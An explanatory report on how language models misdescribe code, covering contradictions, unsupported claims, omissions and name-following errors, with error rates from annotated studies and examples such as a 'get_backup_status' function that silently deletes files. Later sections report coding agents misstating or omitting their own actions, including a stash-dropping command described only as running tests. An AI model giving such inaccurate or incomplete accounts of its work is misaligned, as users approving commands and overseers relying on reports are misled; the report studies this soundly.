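# Faithfulness errors in language models' explanations of code

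## What a code explanation is and how it can be unfaithful

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does. It may be one line above a function or a step-by-step description of a whole program. Programmers write explanations for one another, as comments beside the code or as separate documentation, because reading a sentence is quicker than working through the code. Language models now write them on request, including for people who cannot read the code. Some of these explanations contain false statements, add claims the code doesn't support, or leave out something the code does.

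Code is a list of instructions that a computer carries out literally. Programmers group instructions into named functions and run a whole group by writing its name. The names they choose for functions and the data inside them are called identifiers. Identifiers matter only to human readers, because the program runs the same if one is consistently swapped for another. A function usually passes a result back to the code that ran it, which is called returning a value. Anything else it does, such as deleting a file, sending data or changing a setting, is a side effect.

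Code summarization is the research task of automatically producing a short explanation of code. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) groups it with documentation and longer explanations under the label "Code2NL" (code to natural language).

### From comments to language models

Khan and Uddin (2022), in *Automatic Code Documentation Generation Using GPT-3*, describe two kinds of early system, neither of which translated code. Template systems inserted pieces of the code into set phrases. Retrieval systems picked out informative keywords, or found similar code that somebody had already described and reused the description. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) notes that these methods relied on informative function names and comments and showed no deep understanding of how the code was built.

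Neural networks became the main approach around 2017. In *CodeSum*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2017) treated the task as translation from Java (a programming language) into English. They collected 588,108 Java functions from the code-sharing site GitHub, each paired with the first sentence of its programmer's description. One part of their network turned the code into a numerical representation, and the other produced the English one word at a time, based on the code and the preceding words. Using the code's grammatical tree as input instead of its plain text raised the score from 35.5 to 38.17 on BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference description, here the programmer's sentence.

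That set-up did not compare the output with what the code does. The network learned to write what programmers tend to write about similarly structured code, and Hu and colleagues observed that programmers' descriptions are sometimes missing, incomplete or outdated. They also found that the system was weak when a good description depended heavily on identifiers the programmer had defined.

General language models then made task-specific training unnecessary. Khan and Uddin gave OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model trained on text and public code, one example of a function with its description, then asked it to describe other functions. It averaged 20.63 on BLEU across six programming languages, compared with 18.55 for the best earlier model that had an overall score. Without the example it averaged 12.81, mostly, they thought, because the prompt didn't show the expected format. Codex's descriptions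 averaged eight words. Current models write several sentences or paragraphs, which can be more useful but also contain more statements that could be wrong.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex-D, a variant of Codex that OpenAI's researchers trained to describe code. Their motivation was safety, since the descriptions could let people learn the intent behind code a model had generated. The researchers graded the descriptions by hand and accepted one only if it specified the function's body accurately and uniquely. Some failed descriptions only imitated human comments ("I just found this function online"). In others, the model relied on the function's name and invented a problem unrelated to the body.

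### One function, five explanations

The following function, in the language Python, is short enough to follow without training.

```python
import os

def get_backup_status(folder):
    names = sorted(os.listdir(folder))
    for name in names[:-3]:
        os.remove(os.path.join(folder, name))
    return len(names)
```

The first line inside the function lists the files in a folder and sorts their names. The next two lines delete every file except the last three in the sorted list. The last line returns the length of the original list. Run on a folder of ten files, the function deletes seven without asking for confirmation and returns 10.

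A reader who saw only the name would expect a harmless report. Software engineers recognise this kind of misleading name as a fault. For example, *IDEAL* (2021), a tool that appraises identifiers, has a category for functions whose names start with "get" but that do more than fetch a value.

An explanation is faithful to the code if it describes only what the code does and leaves out nothing the reader needs for the decision at hand. Here is a faithful one, followed by four that fail:

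- Faithful: "Sorts the files in the folder by name, deletes all but the last three, and returns how many files there were before the deletion."
- Contradiction: "Sorts the files in the folder by name, deletes all but the last three, and returns how many files are left."
- Unsupported claim: "Sorts the files in the folder by name, deletes all but the last three, which are the newest backups, and returns how many files there were before the deletion."
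- Omission: "Sorts the files in the folder by name and returns how many it found."
- Name-following error: "Reports whether the backups in the folder are up to date."

A contradiction is a statement the code shows to be false. With ten files in the folder, the function leaves three and returns 10. The two numbers are the same when the folder has three files or fewer, so someone who tried the function on a folder that small would not notice the mistake.

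A claim is unsupported if the code gives no evidence for it. An explanation might say that the function keeps the three newest files, but the code sorts files by name, not by date. The claim is true if the names begin with a date, such as 2026-11-30. It is false if the names run from backup-1 to backup-10, because alphabetical order puts backup-10 straight after backup-1, and the function deletes the newest file.

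An omission is a failure to mention an effect of the code. Every word of the example explanation is correct, but a person who relied on it would lose files.

A name-following error describes what an identifier suggests instead of what the code does. This category identifies where a mistake seems to come from, while the other three describe how an explanation compares with the code, so it will likely overlap with them. The sentence about backups being "up to date" has all four errors. It contradicts the code, because the function returns a number and doesn't check whether anything is up to date. It calls the files backups, which nothing in the body supports, and it omits the deletion.

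Real cases are similar. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Java function named getJobID that only returns −1. IBM's model Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database, looking up the job's ID and storing a "jobStatus". Maharaj and colleagues stress that nothing in the code supports the mention of a database. One could equally call the description a contradiction, since the function's whole body is visible and contains no lookup.

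### Where the terms come from

Most papers on the subject distinguish "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" hallucination. The terms come from work on news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called an error intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material the article did not contain. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the terms more sharply, calling content intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. Maharaj and colleagues apply that version to code. In plain terms, its two categories are contradictions and unsupported claims.

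A statement can be true even if the source doesn't support it. One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. They accepted such additions when background knowledge supported them, but found that more than 90% of the extrinsic material in their news summaries, which came from systems from 2017 to 2020, was wrong.

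It can be hard to decide what counts as evidence for a claim about code, because a claim that one file doesn't support may be well supported by the project as a whole. The example function relies on os.remove, whose behaviour is defined in Python itself and not in the seven lines above. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) found that about 86% of the functions in its test collection depended on code defined elsewhere, so it gives the relevant definitions to whatever judges the explanation. Maharaj and colleagues' annotators, all experienced Java programmers, reported that cases were ambiguous when the code named a function without defining it.

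The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" classify only statements that are present, so they don't cover omissions. Maharaj and colleagues left completeness out of their quality ratings, and Bae and colleagues score four kinds of inconsistency, all in what a summary contains: wrong names, wrong data types, wrong functionality, and irrelevant or unverifiable context. An explanation that doesn't mention the deletion can get a perfect score on such a test.

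### Precision and recall

An explanation's precision is the share of its claims that are true, and its recall is the share of the code's relevant effects that it states.

To compute precision, researchers split a text into atomic claims, each holding a single fact, and check them one at a time. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) does this for code documentation, labelling each claim consistent with the code, inconsistent with it or irrelevant. Recall needs a second list, made independently of the explanation, of the facts that ought to be there. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define both measures for long factual answers:

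precision = supported claims ÷ all claims made

recall = reference facts covered ≥ once ÷ all reference facts

The example function sorts the folder's files by name, deletes all but the last three, and returns the number of files there were before the deletion. The scores below show how well each of the five explanations matches the code.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Reader learns of the deletion |
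|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Contradiction | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | yes |
| Unsupported claim | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Omission | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | no |
| Name-following error | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | no |

The explanation that hides the deletion has perfect precision. Ranked on precision alone, it ties with the faithful one and beats two explanations that would have warned the reader. (The exact fractions depend on how finely one splits the claims, but no way of splitting them brings its precision below 100%.)

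Plain recall does not fully fix this, because it scores the contradiction and the omission the same, at two out of three, even though failing to mention that files will be deleted is much more serious than getting a count wrong. Jafari and colleagues weight the facts by importance. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 on both its relevance to the question and how central it is to the topic, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the deletion gets a 5 on both scales and the other two effects get a 2, their weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Weighted recall is then 1.25 ÷ 1.5, or 83%, for the contradiction, and 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%, for the omission.

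The weights depend on why the reader wants the explanation. For a person deciding whether to run the function, the deletion is nearly all that matters. A programmer trying to find out why a report shows the wrong number of files would care most about the count. This is why the definition of faithfulness above refers to the decision at hand. It also makes recall harder to measure, because someone has to decide what the reader needed before counting what is missing.

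### True to the code or true to the model

"Faithful" has a second, equally established meaning in AI research. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for an explanation that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two senses: in text generation, output is faithful if the input supports it, while in research on reasoning, a stated explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This report uses "faithful" to mean faithful to the code.

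An explanation can be accurate about the code but not about the model's reasons, or the reverse. A model might correctly report that get_backup_status deletes files but claim that it traced the loop, when it had recognised a near-copy from its training data. Another model might wrongly say that the function reports status and, when asked why, answer that it went by the name. That answer may be an accurate account of its reasons, even though its description of the code is false. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that makes the same distinction, warning against confusing faithfulness to a model's decision-making with giving objectively correct arguments.

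Testing faithfulness to a model also requires different evidence from testing faithfulness to code. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness to a model, because people cannot see its reasoning. But a competent programmer can check an explanation of the seven lines by reading them, or by running them on a scratch folder and seeing what is left.

Neither sense of faithfulness is the same as plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an explanation is to humans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility from faithfulness to the model and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals. Name-following errors are likely to be among the most plausible mistakes, because the explanation agrees with the names, the one part of the code that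 a non-programmer can read. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. They worried that a judge would mistake a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. The same concern applies to someone who approves a command because its explanation reads fluently.

A self-description is a model's account of code or a command that it wrote itself. It often mixes claims about what the command does with claims about why the model chose it. The command's effects, such as which files it deletes, don't depend on whether the stated reason matches the model's actual computation.

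### Explaining code and writing code

Most research on "code hallucination" studies errors in the code that models write, rather than either of these. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*. The examples in their taxonomy are calls to library functions that do not exist, a slow sorting method where the user asked for a faster one, and programs that need software the machine lacks. Their taxonomy uses "faithfulness" in another sense, to mean meeting the requirements of the task. Gao and colleagues meant to cover summarization as well, but their search for papers on code used the terms "code generation", "code completion", "code intelligence" and "program synthesis", with no term for summaries or explanations. Bae and colleagues likewise describe factual consistency in code summarization as relatively underexplored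 compared with work on generation.

Results about writing code do not transfer straightforwardly to explaining code, or the reverse. A program that calls a missing function usually stops with an error message, and tests catch many subtler faults. Computers do not execute explanations, so a false one triggers no error, and `get_backup_status` deletes the same seven files no matter how anyone describes it. A model can also write correct code and misdescribe it, or write faulty code and describe the program the user asked for instead. In the second case, a reader who checks the explanation only against the request will find nothing wrong.

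## How often explanations are wrong when experts check them

The most direct way to measure errors in code explanations is to have programmers check the explanations against the code and mark false claims. This is slow, so the samples are small, and most published rates come from models from 2022 to 2024. The rates range from about 3% to more than half, partly because the models differ and partly because annotators counted different things. The share of claims that are wrong is usually far lower than the share of explanations that contain a wrong claim.

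### Comments on Java methods

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, took 180 methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. The methods came from files that had needed a bug fix, and the researchers chose those with the longest human-written comments to give annotators more to check against. Three models from 2023 or early 2024 then wrote a comment for each method from its code: StarCoder (an open model), GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which the study labels GPT-3) and GPT-4.

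Kang and colleagues counted a comment as inaccurate if any phrase in it misdescribed what the method does or what it is for. Earlier studies had asked people to rate accuracy on a scale, but Kang and colleagues objected that it is unclear what an average accuracy of 3.41 means. Their first author compared every generated comment with the developer's comment, the method's code and the code of any methods that method called.

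At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's. With 180 comments per model, GPT-4's true rate could be between about 13% and 24% from sampling error alone. The labels are uncertain too. The second author independently labelled a subset, the first and second authors then discussed it and agreed on labels, and the first author's labels matched the agreed ones 87% of the time. Some comments were hard to judge without specialist knowledge of what the program was for, and only 141 of GPT-3.5's 180 comments got an unambiguous label.

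The methods were probably harder to describe than average, since developers tend to write long comments where there is a lot to explain. The developers' comments also let the annotators catch mistakes that nobody could have found from the code alone.

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four types, here in order of increasing severity:

- Wrong intent: One method sets how a program compresses the contents of a 7z archive. GPT-3.5's comment allowed any option on the program's list of compression methods. The developer's comment allows only four of them.
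- Invented reference: GPT-3.5 described a method called `getOptions` as returning every option that had been added with the `addOption` method. The relevant classes have no `addOption` method.
- Missing context: Another method returns an object of a type called Node. According to GPT-3.5, the object includes start and end locations in the source code. The definition of Node, which was not in the prompt, has no fields for locations.
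- Misread code: A mathematical method returns NaN ("not a number") if one of its inputs is zero or negative. GPT-3.5 wrote that it throws a MathException, meaning that it signals an error the calling program must handle.

The comment that misreads the code plainly contradicts it and could do real damage. A programmer who trusted the comment would write code to catch an exception that is never raised, and the NaN would pass silently into later calculations and turn most of their results into NaN.

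The compression error is different, because neither the method nor its class shows the restriction to four options. The claim is unsupported and false, but a reader with only that code could not have known it was false. A reader who sees only the method would call the claim about Node unsupported, but one who has the whole project would call it a contradiction.

Missing context and misread code were the two more common types of error. Giving the model more of the project might prevent some of the missing-context errors, but Kang and colleagues doubted this would be enough. GPT-3.5 explained the NaN line incorrectly even though the line was in its input.

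### Summaries checked name by name

Maharaj and colleagues, whose `getJobID` example appeared in the previous section, judged much smaller parts of each explanation. Their dataset, CodeSumEval, contains explanations of Java functions from GitHub, written by seven open models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B and two sizes each of IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama 3 and Meta's CodeLlama. For each explanation, they listed the "entities" it mentioned, such as functions, variables and data types, and collected every sentence about each one. Eight annotators, who averaged more than four years of Java experience, then marked each entity's description as correct, incorrect, or "irrelevant" if the sentences did not really describe the entity.

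The annotators judged 9,933 entities in 411 explanations. They marked 9,024 correct, 606 irrelevant and 303 (3.05%) incorrect. An explanation counted as hallucinated if it had at least one incorrect entity, and 130 explanations (31.6%) did. Two separate groups judged 4,354 of the entities. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Maharaj and colleagues' annotators took 30 minutes or more on average to check one explanation, often because they had to look up documentation online. The team had started with 600 functions and seven models, which would have made 4,200 explanations, and cut that to about a tenth. At half an hour each, checking every explanation in the reduced set just once would still take more than 200 hours. Automatic substitutes are hard to find. Kang and colleagues tried nine existing measures on their own labelled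 comments, and none could separate the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones.

The prompt probably raised the error rate because it required the method's "business purpose" as well as its inputs, its outputs and a detailed functional summary. A few lines of Java rarely reveal a business purpose, so a model that gives one will often have to guess.

After marking the errors, the annotators assigned each one a likely cause:

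- Code complexity accounted for 52.1%. Typical cases were long conditions with many parts, several function calls in one expression, functions that call themselves, and functions that share a name.
- Insufficient knowledge was the second most common cause. For example, Granite-20B explained a one-line function that reads a value from a table of query results. It described a check for missing results that the function does not make.
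- Name bias, which roughly corresponds to name-following errors, accounted for 13.2%. `getJobID`, with its imaginary database lookup, belongs here.
- Natural-language context covers comments and log messages in the code that mislead the model. One function contained a disabled line with a pattern for text such as "name=value;". Llama3-70B described the input in that format, although the pattern in use accepts only words followed by semicolons.

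Insufficient knowledge and natural-language context together make up the remaining 34.7%.

These shares are the annotators' informed opinions about why a model went wrong. When a model gave a false description of a complicated function with a suggestive name, they had to decide whether the complexity or the name caused the error. Maharaj and colleagues report that name bias and insufficient knowledge often occurred together, because a model that cannot see a function's definition can only guess from its name. The 13.2% may therefore understate how much names matter. Experiments that change only the names provide better evidence of their effect.

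The count also treats all errors alike. In the paper's example of complexity, a function borrows a connection to a data store. If an error occurs, it returns the connection as broken and sets a variable called `success` to false. CodeLlama-7B wrote that the function returns the connection as broken if `success` is false. This gets the mechanism wrong, because the code never checks the variable for that purpose. But `success` is false in exactly those cases, so a reader who believed the explanation would still predict the right behaviour, while a reader who believed in `getJobID`'s database would not.

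### Counting by claim and by explanation

CodeSumEval reports the same errors both per entity and per explanation. About one entity in 33 was wrong, as was nearly one explanation in three. The second rate is about ten times the first, so quoting only the per-entity rate would make these models look much more reliable than quoting only the per-explanation rate.

The average explanation in the dataset has 9,933 ÷ 411 ≈ 24.2 entities. If each had the same 3.05% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of explanations with at least one error would be:

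1 − (1 − 0.0305)^24.2 ≈ 53%

Of the explanations checked, 130 (31.6%) contained at least one wrong entity. Together they contained 303 wrong entities, or about 2.3 each. Independent errors would have given an average of about 1.4, so the errors cluster in the same explanations.

There are a few likely reasons why errors cluster within explanations. Under this method, a single false sentence can count against every entity it mentions. The dataset also pools stronger and weaker models, and easier and harder functions, so errors will be concentrated where a weaker model explained a harder function. And if a model misunderstands a function in its first sentence, the rest of the explanation will probably reflect that misunderstanding. Whichever reasons apply, a reader who finds one mistake in an explanation has good reason to expect more.

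Errors cluster in a similar way outside code. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a test in which three AI tools answered questions about a set of documents. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Those 12 answers averaged four hallucinations each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

Longer explanations are also more likely to contain an error. At an error rate of 3.05% per claim, and again assuming independence, 14% of explanations with five claims would contain at least one error, compared with 79% of those with fifty. The share of explanations with an error can therefore rise even as the error rate per claim falls, if explanations also get longer.

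Bae and colleagues used a third unit, errors per hundred explanations. They had three models explain the same 100 Python and Java functions, and counted an error only if at least two of three annotators marked it in the same place. They found 159 errors in the explanations by CodeLlama-7B, 132 in those by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 93 in those by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Because one explanation can contain several errors, we can't tell from these totals how many explanations had errors. For gpt-4o-mini, the number could be well below 93.

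Two features of the study raise its error totals. Bae and colleagues deliberately chose functions that depend on code elsewhere, and their prompt told the model to describe the "implementation details" of those other functions while supplying only the code of the function itself. The model could do this only by recalling the missing code or guessing. The annotators also counted irrelevant material as an error. This was the largest category for gpt-4o-mini, with 36 of its 93 errors, while another 28 were errors about what the code does. Their example of irrelevant material is a sentence explaining that Coordinated Universal Time is the standard by which the world sets its clocks, which is true but has no bearing on what the function does.

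### Explanations written for students

*Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) reports a test of OpenAI's Codex on solutions to introductory programming exercises. The researchers asked Codex for numbered, step-by-step explanations and found that 67.2% of the explanation lines were correct.

*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (2023) reports that the model in the same experiment was code-davinci-001, from early 2022, and that 90% of its explanations covered every part of the code. A typical mistake was to write "less than or equal to x" where the code tested for "less than x". A beginner could easily miss this error, which matters only when the two values are equal. By early 2023, the researchers considered ChatGPT's explanations considerably better and more consistently accurate, but they gave no error rate.

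The Codex figure is the share of correct lines, but *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites it as the share of code explanations that were correct. If errors fell independently on 32.8% of lines, only about 14% of five-line explanations would be entirely correct. If errors clustered, that share would be higher, though probably not 67%. The citation also shows how slowly new measurements appear in this field, since the model was four years old by then.

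*Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) presents FLAME, a system that uses a language model to find the faulty lines in a student's program and explain the fault. One of the researchers checked samples from two collections of student programs and judged 59 of 65 explanations correct in one and 52 of 55 in the other, which gives error rates of 9% and 5%.

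These rates exclude programs for which the real fault was not among the five lines FLAME ranked as most suspicious. Explanations of the wrong line would presumably be wrong much more often. Some of the explanations that passed were also of little use. One was only that the program handled escape sequences incorrectly, with no detail about how and no suggested fix.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a human-annotated error rate for ordinary code explanations by the strongest models of late 2026. Two studies from this year cover newer models than the work above, but each measures something slightly different.

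Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small edits that changed how programs behaved. They asked a model to explain the original and changed versions in separate sessions, and a person judged whether the two explanations revealed the change. In one case, the function `get_min` returned the first element of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element first. The changed version returned the last element, but GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest.

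On 50 short human-written programs with three changes each, GPT-4 (the gpt-4-1106-preview version) revealed 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2 revealed 85.3%:

| Kind of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing, repeating or moving a line | 46% | 76% |
| Changing an arithmetic or logical operator | 44% | 88% |
| Changing a constant or parameter | 58% | 92% |
| All 150 changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

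This is strong evidence that explanations have improved. Both models were given the same code, changes and prompt, and a single annotator assessed both, so the annotator's habits should have affected both scores alike. In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2's explanation revealed the change, it also described the changed code as a bug or otherwise incorrect, which is useful but isn't counted in the score.

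GPT-5.2's 22 misses out of 150 (14.7%) include some explanations that were too general to mention the changed detail. Those can still be true, so 14.7% is not the rate of false explanations. The other misses described the original behaviour as if nothing had changed. GPT-4 made the same kind of error after Khatib and colleagues deleted a line that advances a counter in a standard sorting method: it still wrote that the counter advances. Ordinary code departs from familiar patterns less often than deliberately altered code does, so the rate of such errors on ordinary short functions is probably below 14.7%. But readers most need an explanation when code doesn't do what it appears to do, and results on altered programs are a better guide to how models perform in that situation.

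Larger programs are likely to be harder to explain correctly. In a separate test on 324 changes to programs written mostly by GPT-4, two people judged every case and agreed on 96.6%. GPT-4's explanations revealed 76.5% of the changes in single functions, 33.3% in programs with one class, 28.4% in programs with several classes and 17.3% in programs that also ran several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues did not run GPT-5.2 on these programs, but they expected it to do worse than on short functions and better than GPT-4 did.

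Large programs may also be harder for the annotators. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March 2026, read parts of two programs of roughly 24,000 and 28,000 lines and wrote requirements, which are single sentences about what the software must do. PhD students then judged whether the code implemented each one.

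As a control, Korn and colleagues also told the model to write some requirements for which it saw no clear evidence in the code. The judges marked 73.8% of the well-formed ones as implemented. The researchers concluded that the model had often written implemented requirements despite the instruction. They may be right, but the judges may also have accepted weak evidence, since they had an hour each and worked with an AI assistant that pointed them to the lines supposedly responsible. If so, this kind of checking would make a model's descriptions look more accurate than they are.

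Leith's *Between the Commits* (2026) provides the most relevant recent figures for self-descriptions. A Claude Sonnet model, working as a coding agent, wrote a 21,000-line Python tool over several weeks. Leith collected its responses to 678 user instructions, split the responses into single statements, and kept the prominent ones, such as conclusions and summary tables. Two AI systems, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each checked about 3,900 of these statements against the code, test results and session records.

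About 6% of the agent's statements of simple fact were wrong, as were 9% to 10% of its explanations of how existing code worked. Between 22% and 23% of whole responses contained at least one error, excluding proposed fixes. Counting responses instead of statements therefore changes the error rate, and the unit of counting matters as clearly here as in CodeSumEval, though this model is much newer. The true share of faulty responses may be higher because many of the prominent statements were never scored.

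Language models did most of the judging, and one of them was a Claude Sonnet model, like the agent itself. This would be a serious weakness if nobody had checked their verdicts, but Leith reviewed 400 by hand, half of them reports of errors, and agreed with about 98% of the verdicts on facts and on explanations of existing code. The larger limitation is that all the responses come from one project with one user.

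An agent sometimes describes code based on what it expects, even when it has written the code and can run it. In one case, the agent told the user that four functions were "called millions of times", although 33 seconds earlier it had computed the exact counts, and the highest was 296,681. In another, it correctly listed the nine data fields that a change had affected but attributed the result to the wrong part of the program.

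In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in seven agents that wrote documentation for software users. They scored the documentation against criteria that the projects' maintainers had helped validate. In 33.1% of the failures, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. This is a share of failures, so it doesn't give an error rate for the documentation as a whole, but it suggests that unsupported claims are still common even when an agent can search the entire project.

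### Omissions in annotated samples

Almost all of these rates count only false or unsupported statements, so an explanation that failed to mention that the code deletes something would not raise them. The Codex study did check whether explanations addressed every part of the code, but an explanation can address a loop without mentioning what the loop deletes.

Khatib and colleagues' test is more sensitive because an explanation fails if it is too vague to reveal the change. GPT-4 failed this way when the researchers changed a function so that it no longer returned its result. Both of its explanations described the function's search for a value, and neither mentioned returning anything. Khatib and colleagues do not report how many failures were omissions and how many were false statements.

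The closest count of both missing and fabricated information comes from summaries of bug reports, which describe software faults in ordinary language. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarize 80 reports. Three of the researchers labelled the results, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.85. They found information missing in 47.9% of cases and fabricated in 12.3%.

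The set-up favoured omissions, because the prompt told the model not to invent anything and the summaries were limited to 90 or 180 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Explanations of code usually have more room. Even so, counting only fabrications would have missed about four-fifths of the problems in these summaries.

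## Side effects that explanations leave out

Checking an explanation sentence by sentence can't reveal effects that no sentence mentions, so the error rates reported by Kang and colleagues and by Maharaj and colleagues don't count omissions. Finding omissions requires listing the code's effects and checking which ones the explanation covers.

### A command that discards work

Coding agents often show the user a command with a short description before running it. Suppose an agent proposes the following command and describes it as "runs the tests on a clean tree".

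```bash
git stash -u && npm test; git stash drop
```

Git is a program that keeps saved versions of a project, known as commits. The tree is the folder of files a developer is working on, and it is clean if nothing in it has changed since the last commit. The command has three parts:

1. `git stash -u` takes all uncommitted changes out of the folder, including new files, and puts them in a list called the stash.
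2. `npm test` runs the project's tests. Because of the `&&` before it, it runs only if the first part succeeded.
3. `git stash drop` deletes the newest entry in the stash. Because of the `;` before it, it runs whatever happened earlier.

The description is accurate but incomplete. The tests do run on a clean tree, but the third part of the command then deletes the work that the first part put away. Using `pop` instead of `drop` would have restored that work, which is probably what the developer expects.

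If there is nothing to save, `git stash` adds no entry but still succeeds, so the tests run and the last part deletes an older entry, which may hold work the developer set aside weeks ago. The older entry is also deleted if the first part fails, for example during an unresolved merge, but in that case the tests don't run. Git keeps the data from a deleted entry for a while, so an expert can often recover it, but only if someone notices that work is missing.

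The description claims that the tests run and that the tree is clean. Both claims are true, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is one or two effects out of three, depending on whether "on a clean tree" counts as mentioning that the command moves the developer's changes. Either way, the description omits the effect that matters most to someone deciding whether to run the command.

### Kinds of side effect

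AI agents often choose between software tools by reading short descriptions, without seeing the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares such descriptions with the tools' code. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for offering tools to models. The paper sorts undeclared side effects into lasting changes to the system, data sent elsewhere and heavy use of resources. Its examples are three versions of a tool described as "Search local files by name." One also gives every user of the machine full access to the folder, another uploads the search term, and a third indexes the whole disk first.

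For someone reading an explanation of code, these are the effects most worth knowing about:

- Deleted or overwritten files. Overwriting can be harder to notice, because a file with the same name is still there.
- Network traffic. Code may send data out, or download something and run it.
- Changed settings or permissions. These stay in force after the program has finished and can affect other programs.
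- Altered inputs. A function that receives a list may sort or empty that same list, so the code that supplied it finds its own data changed.
- Raised exceptions. An exception stops the program unless the calling code handles it.

It is not always clear whether a side effect is destructive. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) covers 128 functions that AI agents can call. Its researchers worked out most of the effects by running the functions, but they relied on judgement to decide which of the 49 functions that change something are destructive. Two of the researchers and two models from 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, judged this separately. In three cases, both humans disagreed with both models. For example, the models counted overwriting a file's contents as deletion and the humans did not. A count of the deletions that explanations omit would therefore depend on who decided what counts as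 deletion.

### Making the list of effects

Experts can list the effects by hand. Nassif, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generating Unit Tests for Documentation* for exceptions in 11 classes of Apache Commons IO, a mature Java library for working with files. One of the researchers examined the code, tests and documentation of 293 public methods, including the methods they call, and listed 835 exception behaviours. The code had 825 of these, and the other ten were described in the documentation but absent from the code.

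The library's human-written documentation covered 580 of the 825, a recall of 70%. Only ten of its 590 statements about exceptions failed to match the code, a precision of 98%, so checking it sentence by sentence would have made it look nearly perfect. The 70% is generous, because it counts 115 behaviours that were described only broadly. For example, one recurring phrase was that an exception occurs if the source file "is invalid", which doesn't tell the reader whether a missing file or a folder would trigger it.

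The experts' list was incomplete too. Two more researchers independently annotated 20 of the methods. The three found 49 exception behaviours in total, ten of which the first researcher had missed. Most of the ten came from deep inside a chain of called methods, and documentation doesn't typically describe such behaviours. If the first researcher missed the same share everywhere, and the documentation covered none of the missed behaviours, the documentation's recall would fall from 70% to about 56%. Twenty methods is a small sample, but any recall figure based on one person's list is probably too high.

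Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, can follow long chains of calls more thoroughly. Shi and colleagues' tool follows calls within a project up to three levels deep and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. But a static list includes everything that might happen, however unlikely. In *The Exception Handling Riddle*, Kechagia, Fragkoulis and colleagues (2018) used static analysis to find exceptions missing from the documentation of ten versions of Android's programming interface. Slightly under 10% of these exceptions appeared in the 901,274 app crashes they checked.

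The third method is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and record what changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that lists every file a command created, deleted or modified. This method can catch effects that neither the command nor its description reveals. But a run shows only what happens under one set of conditions. Someone who tried the `git stash` command in a folder with unsaved changes and an empty stash would see the loss of the current work but not the danger to older entries.

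### Counting what the explanation covers

With a list of effects in hand, the simplest measure is the share that an explanation doesn't mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, applied this to the final reports of coding agents, using the log of each agent's actions as the list:

omission = 1 − (logged actions the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

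Across 5,115 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code, the average was 0.906, meaning the reports referred to about one action in eleven. That low share is less worrying given that the log included every file the agent opened. A typical session had 59 actions and four claims in the report, and readers don't need a report on all 59. Only 0.3% of all actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Like unweighted recall, the formula counts these the same as any other action, so leaving out the one deletion that mattered barely changes a report's score.

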